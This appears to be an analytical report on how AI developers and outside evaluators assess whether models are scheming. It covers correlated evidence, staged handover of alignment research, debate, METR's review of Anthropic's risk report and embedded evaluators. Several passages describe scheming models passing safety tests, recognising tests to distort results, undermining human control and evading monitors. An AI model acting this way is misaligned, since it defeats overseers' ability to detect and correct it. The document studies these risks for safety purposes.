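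The remaining reason is that aligning a very capable model may require arguments that people can't follow. This is a prediction, and the nearest existing case is in mathematics, where specialists struggled to understand some of OpenAI's manuscripts. Lean can check a proof that nobody understands, but not an argument about what a model will do after deployment.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

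Findings that are each sound can also mislead when combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model passes each of ten studies with probability 0.9, and a scheming model passes each with probability 0.3. Each pass is then three times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming model. If the studies are independent, ten passes favour safety by 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

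Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, in which case a schemer also passes each one with probability 0.9. For example, the studies might all use a scoring script with the same fault. After n passes, the ratio in favour of safety is

0.9ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ)

The top line is the chance that a safe model passes every study. The bottom line is the chance that a schemer passes every study. This chance combines the 90% case in which the assumption holds with the 10% case in which it fails.

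| Studies passed | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of a shared false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 10 to 1 |

A company that started with even odds that its model was scheming would think, after ten passes, that the chance was about 1 in 59,000. The correct figure is 1 in 11, or 9%. If the company had started at 1%, the correct figure after ten passes would be about 0.1%, so the starting estimate also matters a great deal.

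More studies of the same kind hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared assumption. One further study that doesn't rely on it would triple the ratio to 30 to 1. Research that reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1% would raise the ratio to about 100 to 1. Agents that can cheaply produce hundreds of similar studies may therefore add much less to a safety assessment than readers would expect from the number of studies.

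The example is deliberately severe, because the studies are useless if the assumption is false. If a schemer passed each study with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9 in that case, ten passes would still favour safety by about 570 to 1. In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and researchers may not have noticed the assumption.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a company combines evidence of this kind. One of its eight main claims is that severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. Four narrower claims support it, concerning experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately bad training processes, the training of the current models, and the results of alignment tests. Each concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

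Four moderately strong pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone, if they are different enough. With the rates from the example, four independent passes favour safety by 81 to 1, but the shared assumption reduces this to 9 to 1. Anthropic's four kinds of evidence are more varied than ten similar studies. But a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could distort both the earlier experience and the current results, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that it may be underestimating this awareness.

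Using varied methods is one defence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and real use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. A model that recognises tests might pass both the fixed tests and the audits. Monitoring real use would then be more informative than another test, as long as the monitor could recognise bad behaviour.

### Handing over the work in stages

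Bowkis and colleagues based their sketch of automated alignment partly on two essays from early 2025, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. Although the essays predate the paper, they contain possible answers to it.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests starting with experimental work, which people can check in much the same way as other AI research. Agents could then run many experiments on the questions that make the rest of alignment hard to supervise, such as how a model's behaviour in training carries over to new situations. With a good enough theory of this, developers could train agents on tasks they can grade and predict how the agents will perform on tasks that developers can't grade.

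Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) applies the same idea to the models themselves. Developers would first train a model to follow instructions in situations where going rogue could not succeed, and make sure it wasn't faking. They would then study how its behaviour carries over to other situations, until they could be justifiably confident that it would also follow instructions where going rogue could succeed.

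This is a reasonable answer to the worry about trial and error, because most of the experiments take place where failure is harmless, but the final judgement still has to be made. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design good new ones. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn to predict their results without learning to design better tests.

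Clymer's essay, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, sets a more modest goal than working out how to align a vastly superhuman system. Human researchers need only agents that are at least as good at safety research as they are, and good grounds to trust those agents. The agents can then take over the work of aligning their more capable successors. By this standard, agents' errors are acceptable if human researchers would have made worse ones.

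The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether agents judge uncertain evidence as well as experts do. Developers could measure this on finished research projects whose outcomes the agents don't know, as Bowkis and colleagues propose. Small steps between generations should also make each assessment easier, but the risk accumulates over generations. If each of five handovers had an independent 5% chance of letting through a scheming agent, the chance of at least one failure would be 23%. The schemer could then distort the evidence about every later agent.

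*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, comes closest to a direct response, and it mostly concedes the point. It cites Bowkis and colleagues and acknowledges that success on scored tasks may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The study also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

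### Debate and breaking the task into parts

Another approach, called scalable oversight, is to help people judge work that they couldn't judge unaided. In a debate, two agents argue for opposite conclusions, and a person decides the single point that the dispute depends on. Other methods break a large question into smaller ones, have people answer those, and combine the answers.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, some of the smaller questions still require hard judgements, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model reveals about the next agent. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each question correctly, but experts may disagree about this one. Breaking up the task is still useful if the parts are easier than the whole, but whether they are is an open question for alignment research.

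The second difficulty is combining the answers. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so if every step is right, the conclusion is too. In a safety assessment, each part is a probability that may depend on the others. In the example above, a person could correctly find nothing wrong with any of the ten studies, treat them as independent, and so overstate the evidence by a factor of nearly 6,000.

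Debate could still help with this problem. An agent assigned to attack the assessment has a reason to look for an assumption that all ten studies share, and a person may find the assumption easy to recognise once the agent points it out. A model from another company would probably make a better opponent than a second copy of the same model. But the person must then estimate how likely the assumption is to be false, and choosing 10% instead of 1% changes the final ratio tenfold. Debate therefore seems more promising for finding reasons to doubt an assessment than for establishing that a model is safe.

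Bowkis and colleagues also discuss borrowing a method from safety engineering, in which analysts map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. This makes known connections explicit but can't include assumptions nobody has noticed. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check closely. Developers would score the new studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. But if the original conclusions were wrong, studies that reproduced them would still score well.

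### METR's review of a safety claim

In its 186-page risk report, which has had an outside audit, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may help find gaps, but it provides little independent support because models can be lenient about their own work and share blind spots with their copies.

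Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

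METR therefore accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. If a model is safe mainly because it couldn't do much harm, the next one may need a new argument, which METR's agreement about the July models doesn't provide.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples that were missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

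Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes that did not affect METR's conclusions. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automating AI research. Anthropic responded by planning changes to that section. METR assessed those changes too and published both versions of its review with an account of the differences, so readers could see what the criticism had changed.

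### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The company argues that some safety evidence is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders should examine it and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six evaluators have company equipment and workspace.

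A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Transluce will assess the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but also plans to publish findings.

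The evaluators' rights to publish differ. The table draws on *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the terms quoted from Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What the company can restrict | What the evaluator can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | It can require some redactions but can't veto a report | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence |
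| Apollo at OpenAI | It can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | It can request redactions and bars results about internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

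Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September, and Transluce acknowledges that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal messages, which might reveal problems an evaluator wouldn't think to ask about. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

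Giving an evaluator more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's lightweight October review. METR saw far more for its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, but Anthropic heavily redacted that assessment, explaining that the evidence could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

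Transluce's restriction could hide more, because a company may use a model internally for alignment research before releasing it. The public could then learn nothing from Transluce about that model, even though its findings support the next safety assessment.

Apollo's assignment comes closest to testing a shared assumption. Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Reassuring answers to the second and third questions depend partly on the fourth, because a monitor that can't recognise the behaviour will find none even when it occurs.
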